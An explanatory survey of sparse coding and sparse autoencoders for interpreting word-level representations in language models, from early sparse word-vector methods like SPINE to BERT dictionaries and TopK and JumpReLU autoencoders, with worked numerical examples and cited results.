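# Sparse coding layers for interpreting word-level representations in language models

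## Words, tokens and sparse codes

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It represents text internally as vectors, which are lists of several hundred or several thousand numbers with no labels to say what each one means. A sparse coding layer rewrites one such vector as a weighted sum of a few directions chosen from a large set called a dictionary. Each direction, together with its weight, is called a unit. Researchers build these layers hoping that a single unit will mean something on its own, for example that a given word, or one sense of it, has just appeared in the text. Some add the layer to an already trained model, while others train it as part of the model.

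Words are a good place to test the idea because the results can be checked against the text. A human reader can see whether the text contains "left" and can usually tell which sense of the word was meant.

### From a word to a vector and back

The model receives text as tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, which Google released in 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. Many tokens are whole words, but tokens and words don't always correspond. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Harvard", which is one token after a space and two ("Har" and "vard") without one. "Social security" is two tokens, although the phrase has a meaning that neither word has alone.

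Each token has a row in the embedding table, and that row is the vector with which the model starts. In BERT it has 768 entries. The row for "left" is the same in every sentence, so nothing in it can depend on context, and BERT adds to it only markers of position and text segment. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (twelve in the standard small BERT). Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP block, which works on each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling, both blocks add their output to a running sum:

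h⁽ⁱ⁾ = h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

Here a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the attention output at layer i, m⁽ⁱ⁾ is the MLP output, and h⁽ⁱ⁾ is the hidden state, the model's vector for one token position at that layer. After a few layers, the hidden state at "left" contains information from neighbouring tokens. Two occurrences of the word in different contexts therefore have different vectors, which can reflect a difference in sense.

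An output matrix turns the last hidden state into logits, one score for each vocabulary item. The matrix has one row per item, and the item's logit is the dot product of that row with the hidden state, plus a constant in some models. The model then converts the logits into probabilities, for the next token in most current models and for a masked-out token in BERT. Moving the last hidden state in any direction therefore raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others.

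### The sparse code and its objective

Take a hidden state x with d entries. A sparse code approximates it as

x ≈ Φα

where Φ is a matrix with d rows and m columns. Each column has length one and is the direction of one unit. The vector α holds m coefficients, nearly all of them zero. The number of non-zero coefficients is the L0 of the code, and the units they belong to form the active set. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, applied this model to BERT's hidden states with the further condition that no coefficient may be negative, so that a unit is either present to some degree or absent.

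To find the code for a given x, one minimises

‖x − Φα‖² + λ‖α‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second is a constant λ, which the researcher chooses, times the L1 norm of α (the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients). A larger λ gives fewer active units and a worse fit.

L0 would be the ideal penalty, but it is hard to optimise. It jumps from zero to one as soon as a coefficient leaves zero and is flat everywhere else, so an optimiser has no slope to follow, and an exact solution generally requires a search through subsets of units that quickly becomes infeasible. L1 has a slope, makes the problem convex, and still produces exact zeros. For example, if a single unit's best coefficient without the penalty is a positive number c, its best coefficient with the penalty is c − λ/2, or zero when c is smaller than λ/2. With λ at 0.2, a coefficient of 0.9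 becomes 0.8 and one of 0.05 becomes zero. A penalty on the squared coefficient would shrink both in proportion and make neither zero. The drawback of L1 is that the surviving coefficient is too small, here 0.8 instead of 0.9.

Yun and colleagues learn the dictionary Φ by alternating between two steps. They hold Φ fixed and solve for the codes of a batch of hidden states, then hold the codes fixed and adjust Φ. They cap the length of Φ's columns because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without making the codes sparser, by doubling every column and halving every coefficient. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the most common kind of sparse layer today, replaces the search for α with a small network that computes it in one pass.

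Usually m is larger than d, so the d numbers in a vector are not enough to determine the m numbers in its code. For example, three unit directions 120 degrees apart in a flat plane sum to zero, so a vector of length one along the first direction has the code (1, 0, 0), but also (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) and infinitely many others. The first code has an L1 norm of 1 and the second has 2.5. The L1 penalty selects the first, which has only one active unit. Preferring sparse codes thus makes it possible to choose among the many that fit. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Monosemanticity* that this is the classic problem of compressed sensing, the recovery of a long sparse vector from a short one. Recovery can fail if too many units are active at once or if their directions are too alike. A larger m is worth this risk because there are far more than 768 things worth recording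 about a token, and BERT's vocabulary alone has about forty times that many items.

### Why not read the neurons?

One could try to interpret some of the numbers already in a model without using a dictionary. Researchers have called two different sets of these numbers "neurons", and the difference affects how to interpret the evidence.

There is little reason to expect the individual coordinates of a hidden state to mean anything. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make this argument for word embeddings. They point out that applying an invertible matrix to all the vectors, and its inverse in the weights that follow, gives an identical model with completely different coordinates. Yun and colleagues examined the individual dimensions of BERT's hidden states and found that they were not semantically meaningful.

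The other set lies inside the MLP block, where each value passes separately through a nonlinear function. This distinguishes the axes from other directions, so it is reasonable to look for what each neuron responds to. Neurons often respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and such neurons are usually called polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues describe one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

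Gurnee and colleagues also found that information about words can be spread across neurons that can't be interpreted individually. For each of 21 compound terms, such as "social security", they looked for neurons that respond to the whole term but not to either half alone. Many neurons seemed almost perfect, but on a wider body of text they also fired on many unrelated phrases. The summed activations of three such neurons, however, separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed.

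The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features of its input than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction almost perpendicular to the others. High-dimensional spaces have room for many such directions. One active feature then looks like slight activity in several others, but this interference is small if few features are active at a time. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks that had to represent 20 artificial features in 5 dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually active, the networks kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks stored additional ones in overlapping directions. If language models do the same, a sparse code with more units than dimensions is a sensible way to look for those directions.

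Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what generalises from their toy networks to real ones. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) note that most work on superposition has assumed sparse and uncorrelated features. Words in running text, however, are clearly correlated.

A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition either. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one on-off neuron and four equally likely inputs, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires on only one input, the other three leave three equally likely tokens, and the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on two, there are always two equally likely tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the model has no superposition.

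In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. About 200 neurons inside the MLP blocks were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost completely, which makes neurons roughly as compact a description as SAE units. This doesn't show that each neuron stands for a word, but it weakens the assumption that neurons are a hopeless starting point. Using the outputs of the MLP blocks instead of the values inside them required about 100 times as many neurons.

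### Looking for words in BERT's neurons

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) searched for the input that most strongly activates a chosen neuron. They froze BERT, placed a random vector where a single word would go, and adjusted that vector step by step to raise the neuron's activation. The vector did not have to correspond to a real word. They then compared it with the embedding of every vocabulary item by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

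Across a random sample of 924 single neurons, the optimised inputs produced a mean activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best real word for each neuron. The nearest vocabulary item had a mean similarity of only 0.12 to the optimised input. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit".

The researchers then studied groups of neurons, using 100 target words. They chose 80 at random and 20 by hand to make sure that common words were included. For each word, they selected the neurons it activated most, either in absolute terms or relative to the highest activation that any vocabulary item produced in that neuron. They then searched for an input that raised the group's average activation and checked whether the vocabulary item closest to that input was the target word.

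| Neurons in the group | 10 | 100 | 250 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by absolute activation | 1% | 22% | 36% | 53% |
| Selected by relative activation | 0% | 48% | 67% | 65% |

With 250 neurons selected by relative activation, the search found the target word among some 30,000 candidates 67% of the time, but with 10 neurons it almost never did.

The 67% is less impressive than it looks because the word itself determined which neurons went into the group, which Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge may seem circular. The pattern across 250 neurons is often enough to identify the word, but this does not show that BERT sets aside a cluster of that size for each word.

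The failure with 10 neurons also has more than one possible explanation. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that 10 neurons or fewer certainly do not encode a word, but they also note that an unconstrained search can produce vectors that resemble no word. With groups of 10 selected by relative activation, the optimised inputs reached a mean activation of 8.9, against 1.1 for the target words, so the search had found something other than the word.

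The study is also limited because its "neurons" are the 768 outputs of each layer, the kind of coordinate that Arora and colleagues found much less compact than the values inside the MLP block, and because the words appeared without context. It is best read as evidence that a word in BERT is spread over many output coordinates. Such a word can still have a sparse code. A column of Φ can put weight on all 768 coordinates at once, so a word that occupies 250 of them may need only one unit.

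### Three claims about a unit and a word

When a researcher labels a unit with a word, the label can mean that the unit fires on the word, that it tracks the word's meaning, or that the model uses the unit. Much of the confusion in this field comes from treating evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. The word "left" is enough to show how the three claims differ.

Yun and colleagues trained one dictionary on the hidden states of all of BERT's layers and followed its unit 30 from layer to layer. At layer 0, the unit responded to the word "left" regardless of its meaning. Its strongest activations included uses about someone who left his family, the left wing of a party and a left hand, and it was no more active on the verb than on other uses.

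By layer 4, the strongest activations were all on "left" in the sense of departing. Yun and colleagues checked this against the Brown corpus, a collection of English texts with a part-of-speech tag on every word. A simple classifier given only the activation of unit 30 distinguished the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 96.5%. A version of BERT further trained for part-of-speech tagging scored 96.3%. This is good evidence that the unit distinguishes uses of the word, but slightly weaker evidence about meaning, because the tags record grammar. In "what was left of the storm", for example, "left" is also a verb form, but it means "remaining".

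These results don't establish that BERT uses the unit, because the researchers measured activations without intervening on the model. Later layers might get the sense of "left" from this direction, get it from another direction that carries the same information, or not use it at all. The dictionary's training objective can't settle the question either, since it includes only the hidden state and its reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a unit's downstream effects play no part in training and can therefore serve as an independent check on its interpretation.

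Researchers can test whether a model relies on a unit with an intervention such as ablation, in which they subtract the unit's contribution from the hidden state and run the rest of the model. For "left", they would remove unit 30 at layer 4 and check whether BERT's predictions for the surrounding words still fit a departure. If they did, the unit would track that sense, but BERT would not rely on it for those predictions.

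Ablations on other units suggest the answer will often be a matter of degree. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied units that fire on one vocabulary item, in six models and three families of SAEs. Deleting such a unit lowered the model's logit for its token in 178 of 208 layer conditions. In the LlamaScope family, however, the token returned to within a factor of two of its earlier rank 96 to 98% of the time.

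## Sparse codes for words taken out of context

Researchers began learning sparse codes for words several years before BERT. They worked on fixed word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every sentence, much like a row of BERT's embedding table. These vectors come from statistics about which words occur near each other. GloVe fits them to the logarithms of co-occurrence counts, while word2vec trains them to predict whether two words occur together. Both methods give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts.

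The individual entries of a dense word vector mean little. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) took the entries with the largest absolute values in GloVe's vector for "internet" and listed the words that scored highest on each. One list began with "thousands", "residents" and "palestinian", and another with "nhl", "writer" and "writers". Early researchers on sparse codes tried to replace such entries with units whose highest-scoring words belong together.

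### Dictionaries learned from word statistics

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) introduced non-negative sparse embeddings in *Learning effective and interpretable semantic models using non-negative sparse embedding*. They worked directly from co-occurrence statistics, with one row of numbers x for each word, and learned a dictionary of 1,000 units. Apart from constants, they minimised the same objective that Yun and colleagues later used for BERT, summed over the vocabulary, and likewise allowed no negative coefficients. The L1 penalty makes the codes sparse, and the ban on negative coefficients is meant to make them resemble the way people describe things. People asked by psychologists to describe something tend to list a few properties that it has, not the many that it lacks. Subramanian and colleagues give the example of Pittsburgh, for which someone might mention the large bridges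 and erratic weather, but hardly the absence of the Statue of Liberty. A non-negative code for "Pittsburgh" would have the same form, since an active unit can only add to the description. Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot (2024), in *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding*, find that most later methods for interpretable word vectors also use many units, with few of them active and none negative.

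*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) applied sparse coding to pretrained vectors, including GloVe and word2vec. Its objective adds a term, τ‖Φ‖², which penalises long dictionary columns, with τ set to keep their lengths close to one. The main version allows negative coefficients. A second version requires non-negative coefficients and then replaces every non-zero one with 1, so each unit is either present or absent for a given word.

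The L1 penalty produces exact zeros at the optimum, but ordinary gradient steps may never reach them. Faruqui and colleagues therefore used an optimiser that keeps a running average of the slope of the reconstruction error with respect to each coefficient. If the magnitude of that average is at most λ, the optimiser sets the coefficient to zero. A unit stays active only if moving its coefficient away from zero reduces the error faster than it increases the penalty.

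The resulting codes are sparse mainly relative to their length. The researchers expanded GloVe vectors from 300 entries to 3,000 units, of which 91% were zero for an average word. That leaves about 270 active units, hardly fewer than the original 300 entries. When they expanded a smaller set of vectors from 50 entries to 500 units, 98% were zero, which leaves about ten active. But the three animal words they plotted from this set had 102 active units in common, so some words must have far denser codes than average.

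Subramanian and colleagues later applied this method to GloVe, using 1,000 units, and looked at the top units for some words. For "mathematics", these included one led by "particles" and "electrons", one whose top words were "algebra", "finite", "radcliffe", "mathematical" and "encryption", and one with "standardized", "broadcasting" and "motorway" near the top. The code is easier to read than the original vector, but one of these three units still makes no sense.

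### An autoencoder for word vectors

SPINE, the method that Subramanian and colleagues proposed instead, is an early relative of today's SAEs. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units computes the code z from the word vector x, then rebuilds the vector from the code:

z = f(Wx + b),  x̂ = Vz + c

W and V are matrices and b and c are vectors, all learned during training. The function f sets negative values to zero and caps the rest at one. The researchers trained the network on 15,000 common words, adding random noise to the inputs.

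The training loss adds two penalties to the squared reconstruction error. The first is the square of any amount by which a unit's average activation over the vocabulary exceeds a target, which was 0.15 in the final version. This alone doesn't ensure sparsity, because with a target of 0.5 and four words, a unit could avoid the penalty by taking the value 0.5 on all four. The second penalty adds z(1 − z) for every unit and word, where z is the unit's activation. This is 0.25 when z is 0.5 and zero when z is 0 or 1, so the unit in the example now has a lower penalty if it is fully on for two words and off for the other two. Adding the second penalty made the codes 22% sparser for GloVe and 67% sparser for word2vec at a similar reconstruction error.

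Subramanian and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty and got less coherent units for the same reconstruction error. They point out that the L1 penalty does not depend on how activity is spread over the dictionary. The penalty is the same whether one unit is on for every word and another is never on, or each is on for half the words. Setting a target for each unit's average activity favours the even spread.

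In the sparse codes derived from word2vec, the top three units for "internet" concerned hacking and spam, browsers and downloads, and mobile phone networks. For "remote", two units concerned poor or mountainous places and villages, while a third had "button", "click" and "keyboard" among its top words, so the code seems to capture two senses of "remote". But in the codes derived from GloVe, all three top units for "remote" concerned regions and landscapes.

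### Senses as shared units

There is a mathematical argument for why one vector might contain several senses in a form that sparse coding can recover. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, imagine that someone labels every occurrence of "tie" with its sense and trains a separate vector for each. They argue that the ordinary vector is close to a weighted sum of these:

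v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + α₃v(tie₃) + …

The vector for "tie" should be a weighted average of the vectors for its senses, where each weight is the share of occurrences that have that sense. This follows if a slowly drifting topic vector generates the text, and a word is more likely the better its own vector matches the current topic. One can then obtain a word's vector by averaging the vectors of the words around it, over all its occurrences, and applying a linear map that is the same for every word. The average over all occurrences of "tie" is the weighted average of the averages for each sense, and a linear map preserves weighted sums.

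To test this, Arora and colleagues chose pairs of words at random and replaced both words in each pair with a single made-up word throughout their corpus. They then trained a vector for each made-up word and compared it with the predicted sum. The cosine similarity was about 0.9 with ten pairs and still above 0.7 with 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary.

The sum alone doesn't reveal the senses, because infinitely many sets of vectors add up to the vector for "tie". Arora and colleagues narrow the choice by making words share their units. They minimise

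Σ ‖v − Φα‖², with at most five non-zero coefficients in each α

over all words at once, using about 2,000 units. A hard limit on L0 takes the place of the L1 penalty. Since there are far fewer units than words, each unit has to serve many words, and a direction for clothing can serve "shoe" and "jacket" as well as "tie". Raising the limit above five did not help. The squares of a word's coefficients can add up to little more than the squared length of its vector, so extra coefficients have to be small and are hard to tell from noise.

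These are the words nearest to each of the five units for "tie" and "spring":

| "tie" | "spring" |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | beginning, until, months |
| season, teams, winning | dampers, brakes, suspension |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | flower, flowers, flowering |
| wires, cables, wiring | creek, brook, river |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | humid, winters, summers |

The units match dictionary senses only loosely. Two units for "tie" concern sport, and the season of spring seems to be spread over several units. The opera unit is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues report that the last one or two units are often wrong.

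A "police lineup" test measured how well the units matched word senses. It used 200 words with a total of 704 senses from WordNet, a lexical database, and described each sense with eight related words. For "bat", one description began "navigate nocturnal mouse wing". The algorithm had to pick out a word's true senses from a list of 20. When it chose four, 65% of its choices were right and it found 75% of the true senses, similar to non-native English speakers. With non-negative sparse embeddings, the two percentages were 25 and 28 points lower. The algorithm's performance doesn't come from the units alone, however. The 2,000 units are too coarse to separate WordNet's far more numerous senses, and the algorithm also compared each description with the word's own vector.

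### Words as the units

In all four methods, someone has to work out what a unit means from its top words. *Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020) avoids this step by using the vectors of 3,000 ordinary words as the columns of Φ, so each unit is labeled with a word. The objective is again squared error plus an L1 penalty, but only the code α has to be found.

Templeton added 11 directions for grammatical and other general properties, such as being a noun, a plural or capitalised. Without them, each word's direction carried some grammar along with its meaning. Templeton therefore removed these directions from the word vectors in the dictionary and gave each new word its grammatical coefficients separately, without a sparsity penalty. Leaving those out, the code for "carbon" begins

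carbon ≈ 0.79 nitrogen + 0.30 fossil + 0.13 wood + 0.11 global + 0.10 atoms + …

and goes on to "aluminum", "greenhouse" and "forestry". This is easy to read as chemistry plus climate. Negative coefficients are harder to interpret. "Churchill" has 0.84 of "wartime" and 0.36 of "statesman", but also −0.14 of "astronomer".

A built-in label can also mislead. The words that scored highest on the unit for "shall" were "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby". Templeton concluded that the unit tracks a formal, somewhat archaic tone, which few people would guess from the label.

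### The word intrusion test

So far the evidence for readable units has been a handful of examples. The standard way to go beyond examples is the word intrusion test. Chang, Gerrish and colleagues developed it in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) for topic models, which find themes in collections of documents.

To apply the test to a sparse code, a researcher picks a unit, ranks the vocabulary by each word's value on that unit, and takes the top four words. The researcher then adds an intruder from the bottom half of the ranking, usually a word in the top 10% for some other unit, so that it doesn't stand out merely because it is obscure. A judge sees the five words in random order and has to find the intruder. In one question from Faruqui and colleagues, the intruder was "identity" and the other words were "naval", "industrial", "technological" and "marine". Random guessing would succeed 20% of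 the time.

Faruqui and colleagues tested 25 dimensions from each of four sets of vectors, before and after sparse coding, with three judges per question. The judges' average accuracy rose from 57% to 71%. Faruqui and colleagues describe this in their text as a rise in agreement between judges, but their results table lists the figures as accuracy. Agreement rose from 70% to 77%, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, rose from 0.40 to 0.45.

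Subramanian and colleagues ran a larger test with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They tested a random 300 of the 1,000 units for SPINE and for Faruqui's method, as well as the original vectors. Three workers answered each question, and the majority answer was used. All three agreed nearly half the time on SPINE's units and about a fifth of the time on the original vectors.

Templeton used the test to check whether labels help. Some judges saw only the five words, and others also saw the unit's label as a hint, for example "ant" above "beetle", "insect", "devote", "bee" and "ants". The hint raised accuracy from 80% to 84%, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time if hints had no effect. The labels give some information about the top words, although most units were clear enough without them.

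| Test | Original vectors | Faruqui's method | The test's own new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues, four sets of vectors | 57% | 71% | – |
| Subramanian and colleagues, GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |
| Templeton, FastText vectors | 31% | 77% | 80%, or 84% with labels |

Faruqui's method scored from 28% to 77% across the tests, so the percentages can't be compared between them. The choice of units is one likely reason. Faruqui and colleagues took the units whose values varied most over the vocabulary, while the other two tests used random samples. Subramanian and colleagues also gave the method only 1,000 units, whereas Templeton gave it 3,000 and kept capitalised words and non-words out of the questions. Tuning also matters, because Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings with an automatic measure of coherence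 that tracks human judgements, but ran Faruqui's method with settings its inventors had chosen for a word similarity task. SPINE's lead is large, but some of it may come from being tuned for the quality the test measures.

That quality is whether people think a unit's top words belong together. The test is narrow because the judges see four words, while a unit may be active on thousands. *Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation* (Xia and Zhu, 2023) reports that 85% of the values in SPINE's codes are zero. On a vocabulary of 15,000 words, the average unit would then be active on about 2,250. A unit could pass the test on "button" and "click" and still respond to hundreds of unrelated words further down the list, much as Gurnee and colleagues' neurons for compound terms fired on unrelated phrases.

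A coherent unit may also not reappear when the model is retrained. Xia and Zhu trained SPINE twice and found that the top five units overlapped by only 7%. Prouteau and colleagues compared ten runs and found that more than 80% of a word's nearest neighbours usually changed from one SPINE model to another. Some of that change comes from word2vec, where 38% to 50% of the neighbours changed. The units of Arora and colleagues seem more stable, since a large fraction had a very close counterpart when the researchers restarted training from different random values.

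Coherence also doesn't guarantee that the code is faithful to the vector. Chang and colleagues had already found that topic models that predict unseen text better may have less meaningful topics. When Subramanian and colleagues gave SPINE 2,000 units or more, coherence improved but the codes became much less useful for classifying text. Templeton measured the loss with analogies such as "man" is to "woman" as "king" is to "queen". Accuracy was 88% with the original vectors, 33% with vectors rebuilt from codes with about 20 active units, and 83% with vectors rebuilt from codes with 127.

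Faruqui and colleagues found that sparse codes beat the original vectors by an average of 4.2 points across tasks that included classifying questions and judging the sentiment of film reviews. Templeton also trained a simple classifier on film reviews, and its weights were strongly negative for the "dreadful" and "horrible" units and strongly positive for "fabulous". The classifier must use the units, because they are its only input. But Templeton built it on top of the codes, so its weights can't show what a language model would do with the same information. A fixed word vector is a row in a table, with no later layers that could use or ignore a unit.

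## Dictionaries and sparse autoencoders added to a trained model

Researchers extend sparse coding from fixed word vectors to hidden states by running a trained model on a large body of text without changing its weights, saving the hidden states, and fitting a dictionary to them.

### One dictionary for all of BERT's layers

Yun and colleagues used one dictionary for all of BERT's layers because each layer adds its output to a running sum. They expected information from lower layers to persist in higher ones, where the same unit could still represent it. Common words such as "the" would have dominated the training data, so they gave less weight to vectors from more frequent tokens.

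Yun and colleagues averaged each unit's 1,000 largest coefficients at each layer to find the layers where it is strongest. This average changes smoothly with depth. Units that are strong in the early layers fade slowly, and units that belong to higher layers build up over several layers. The researchers describe three kinds of unit: word-level, sentence-level and long-range.

Word-level units usually peak in early layers. Besides unit 30 for "left", there are units for "mind" and for "park" in names such as Linkin Park. Unit 47 responds to "tree", "trees" and "plant", so it is not tied to a single word. Some of the labels are too narrow. Yun and colleagues labelled unit 33 as the noun "light", meaning what makes things visible, but their example contexts include a light-brown Volkswagen, a light-industrial building and pirates portrayed in a sympathetic light. These examples show that the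 unit responds to the word "light", but not that it responds specifically to that meaning.

Sentence-level units respond to patterns that extend over several words. For some of them, Yun and colleagues took the 200 strongest activations at a layer and recorded how many fitted the unit's label:

| Unit and label | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13: a measurement with its conversion in parentheses | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |
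| 184: an institution followed by its abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |
| 195: a list of nouns | 8% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 42: something unfortunate happened | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At layers 4 and 6, unit 13 responds to parts of its later pattern, such as numbers and parentheses.

They also tested unit 35, labelled "consecutive adjectives", on sentences they had edited. Its activation was 9.5 on a review that called an album's songs "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun" and "silly". Other enthusiastic adjectives gave 9.2, negative ones 8.2, and neutral ones such as "smooth" and "electronic" 6.2. An unrelated sentence with a quotation mark gave zero. The unit depends on a run of adjectives, but the drop for neutral ones suggests it also responds to strong opinions, which the label omits.

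Long-range units depend on text that may be many words away. Unit 297 responds to repetition, such as a second occurrence of the phrase "can't get you out of my head", and unit 322 responds to the opening of a biography. To see which words mattered, Yun and colleagues replaced random words with an "unknown" token, recorded the unit's activation each time, and fitted a linear model with one weight per word. In the biography examples, the date of birth, names, family relations and career all had high weights. The researchers couldn't distinguish long-range units from sentence-level ones by their layer curves, so they sorted them by hand.

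### Finding the code by repeated steps

Yun and colleagues had to solve an optimisation problem for every hidden state they encoded. They used an algorithm called FISTA, which usually converged within 300 steps, but they ran it for 1,000 to be safe.

For example, a dictionary of three units with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild the hidden state x = (1.5, 2) exactly in more than one way. The third unit can do it alone with a coefficient of 2.5, or the first two can do it together with coefficients of 1.5 and 2. The L1 norms of these codes are 2.5 and 3.5, so the L1 penalty favours using the third unit alone.

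A basic version of the algorithm, without the acceleration that FISTA adds, starts with all coefficients at zero and repeats the update

α ← max(0, α + ½Φᵀ(x − Φα) − λ/4)

The term x − Φα is the part of x that the current code does not reconstruct. Its dot product with each direction shows which coefficients should rise. The update then subtracts a constant from each coefficient for the L1 penalty and sets any negative coefficients to zero.

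With λ at 0.2, the first step gives the code (0.7, 0.95, 1.2), which already rebuilds x as (1.42, 1.91). But all three units are active, and the reconstruction error does little to favor one over another. The penalty has to move the weight to the third unit, and it lowers the other two coefficients by 0.01 or less per step, so they take about 120 steps to reach zero. The third coefficient ends at 2.4, which is 2.5 minus the usual shrinkage of λ/2.

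### Finding the code in one pass

A sparse autoencoder computes the code directly. It has the same form as SPINE, but researchers train it on hidden states from running text instead of a list of word vectors:

z = σ(Wx + b),  x̂ = Vz + c

The first equation is the encoder and the second is the decoder. The columns of V are the unit directions, and the rule σ sets most entries of the code z to zero. The simplest rule is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The usual training loss for a ReLU SAE is

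‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The objective is the same as in sparse coding, but training adjusts the encoder and decoder together. The encoder is fixed after training, so encoding a new hidden state takes one matrix multiplication instead of hundreds of steps.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, so W is the transpose of V. This halves the memory needed and gives each unit a single direction. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) starts training with W as the transpose of V but then lets the two matrices diverge.

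An untrained encoder of this kind, with no bias, simply takes the dot product of x with each direction. For x = (1.5, 2), the dot products are 1.5, 2 and 2.5. All are positive, so ReLU keeps all three units active, and the decoder returns

1.5(1, 0) + 2(0, 1) + 2.5(0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)

This is twice x, because the third unit represents the same content as the other two together.

Training on reconstruction error alone could fix this by halving every coefficient. The resulting code, (0.75, 1, 1.25), rebuilds x exactly but leaves all three units active. The sparsity penalty is needed to set the other two units to zero, and it favors using the third unit alone because that code has an L1 norm of 2.5 rather than 3.

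The encoder can set the first unit to zero on x by using the weights (1, −0.75) instead of (1, 0). The first unit still has the value 1 on its own direction, but zero on the third unit's direction. The weights (−1.33, 1) do the same for the second unit. No such weights exist for the third unit, because its direction is a positive mixture of the other two. Any weights that give it a positive value on its own direction also give it a positive value on at least one of the others. With its original weights, for example, it has a value of 1.6 on the vector (0, 2), which the second unit can represent alone.

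Sparse coding can correct a false activation by checking what remains to be explained after each step. An SAE encoder computes the code in one pass, which is a disadvantage because it sets each unit from a single weighted sum and must rely on the rule σ to remove false activations.

### Three rules for the active set

In the example, a good rule would set the third unit's 1.6 on (0, 2) to zero but leave its 2.5 on (1.5, 2) unchanged.

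ReLU can't remove the false positive and also keep the true coefficients accurate. A bias of −1.6 removes the false positive, but it also reduces the true coefficient from 2.5 to 0.9. Larger encoder weights could restore the 2.5, but then a vector twice as long would get a coefficient of 9.4 instead of 5. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) describe this as a choice between too many active units and coefficients that are too small. The L1 penalty shrinks the coefficients further.

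Gao and colleagues applied TopK to language models. It keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed JumpReLU, which gives each unit its own threshold, sets values below it to zero, and leaves values above it unchanged.

| Rule | Third unit on (0, 2) | Third unit on (1.5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| ReLU, bias of −1.6 | 0 | 0.9 |
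| TopK, k = 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| JumpReLU, threshold of 2 | 0 | 2.5 |

TopK simplifies training because k fixes L0 in advance, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty and its main term is the squared error. But every token gets the same number of units, whether it is a comma or a rare technical term. JumpReLU lets the number vary, but its fixed threshold can miss weak activations. If x were half as long, the third unit's value would be 1.25, which is below the threshold, so the unit would output zero.

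JumpReLU SAEs are trained with a penalty of λ times L0 itself, which has no slope for an optimiser to follow on any single token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues get around this by considering the average over many tokens. A slightly higher threshold switches the unit off for a few of them, so the average loss changes smoothly. Its slope with respect to the threshold θ is

(E − λ) p(θ)

where p(θ) is the density of tokens whose value lies right at the threshold, and E is the average rate at which the squared error rises as the unit switches off for them. If the unit reduces the error by less than λ on these borderline tokens, training raises the threshold. In practice, the researchers estimate the slope from tokens in a narrow window around θ.

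Gao and colleagues found that TopK gave better reconstructions than ReLU at the same L0, and the gap grew as they added units. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared TopK and JumpReLU on three layers of Google's Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of about 131,000 units. JumpReLU was as good or slightly better, and human raters found the units about equally interpretable. Both rules produced some units that fire on more than 10% of tokens and tend to be harder to interpret, but these made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or at most about 80 units.

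### Large dictionaries and dead units

Bricken and colleagues expanded a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 units. Within a year, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained ReLU SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million units on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. In each of the three SAEs, on average, fewer than 300 units were active per token.

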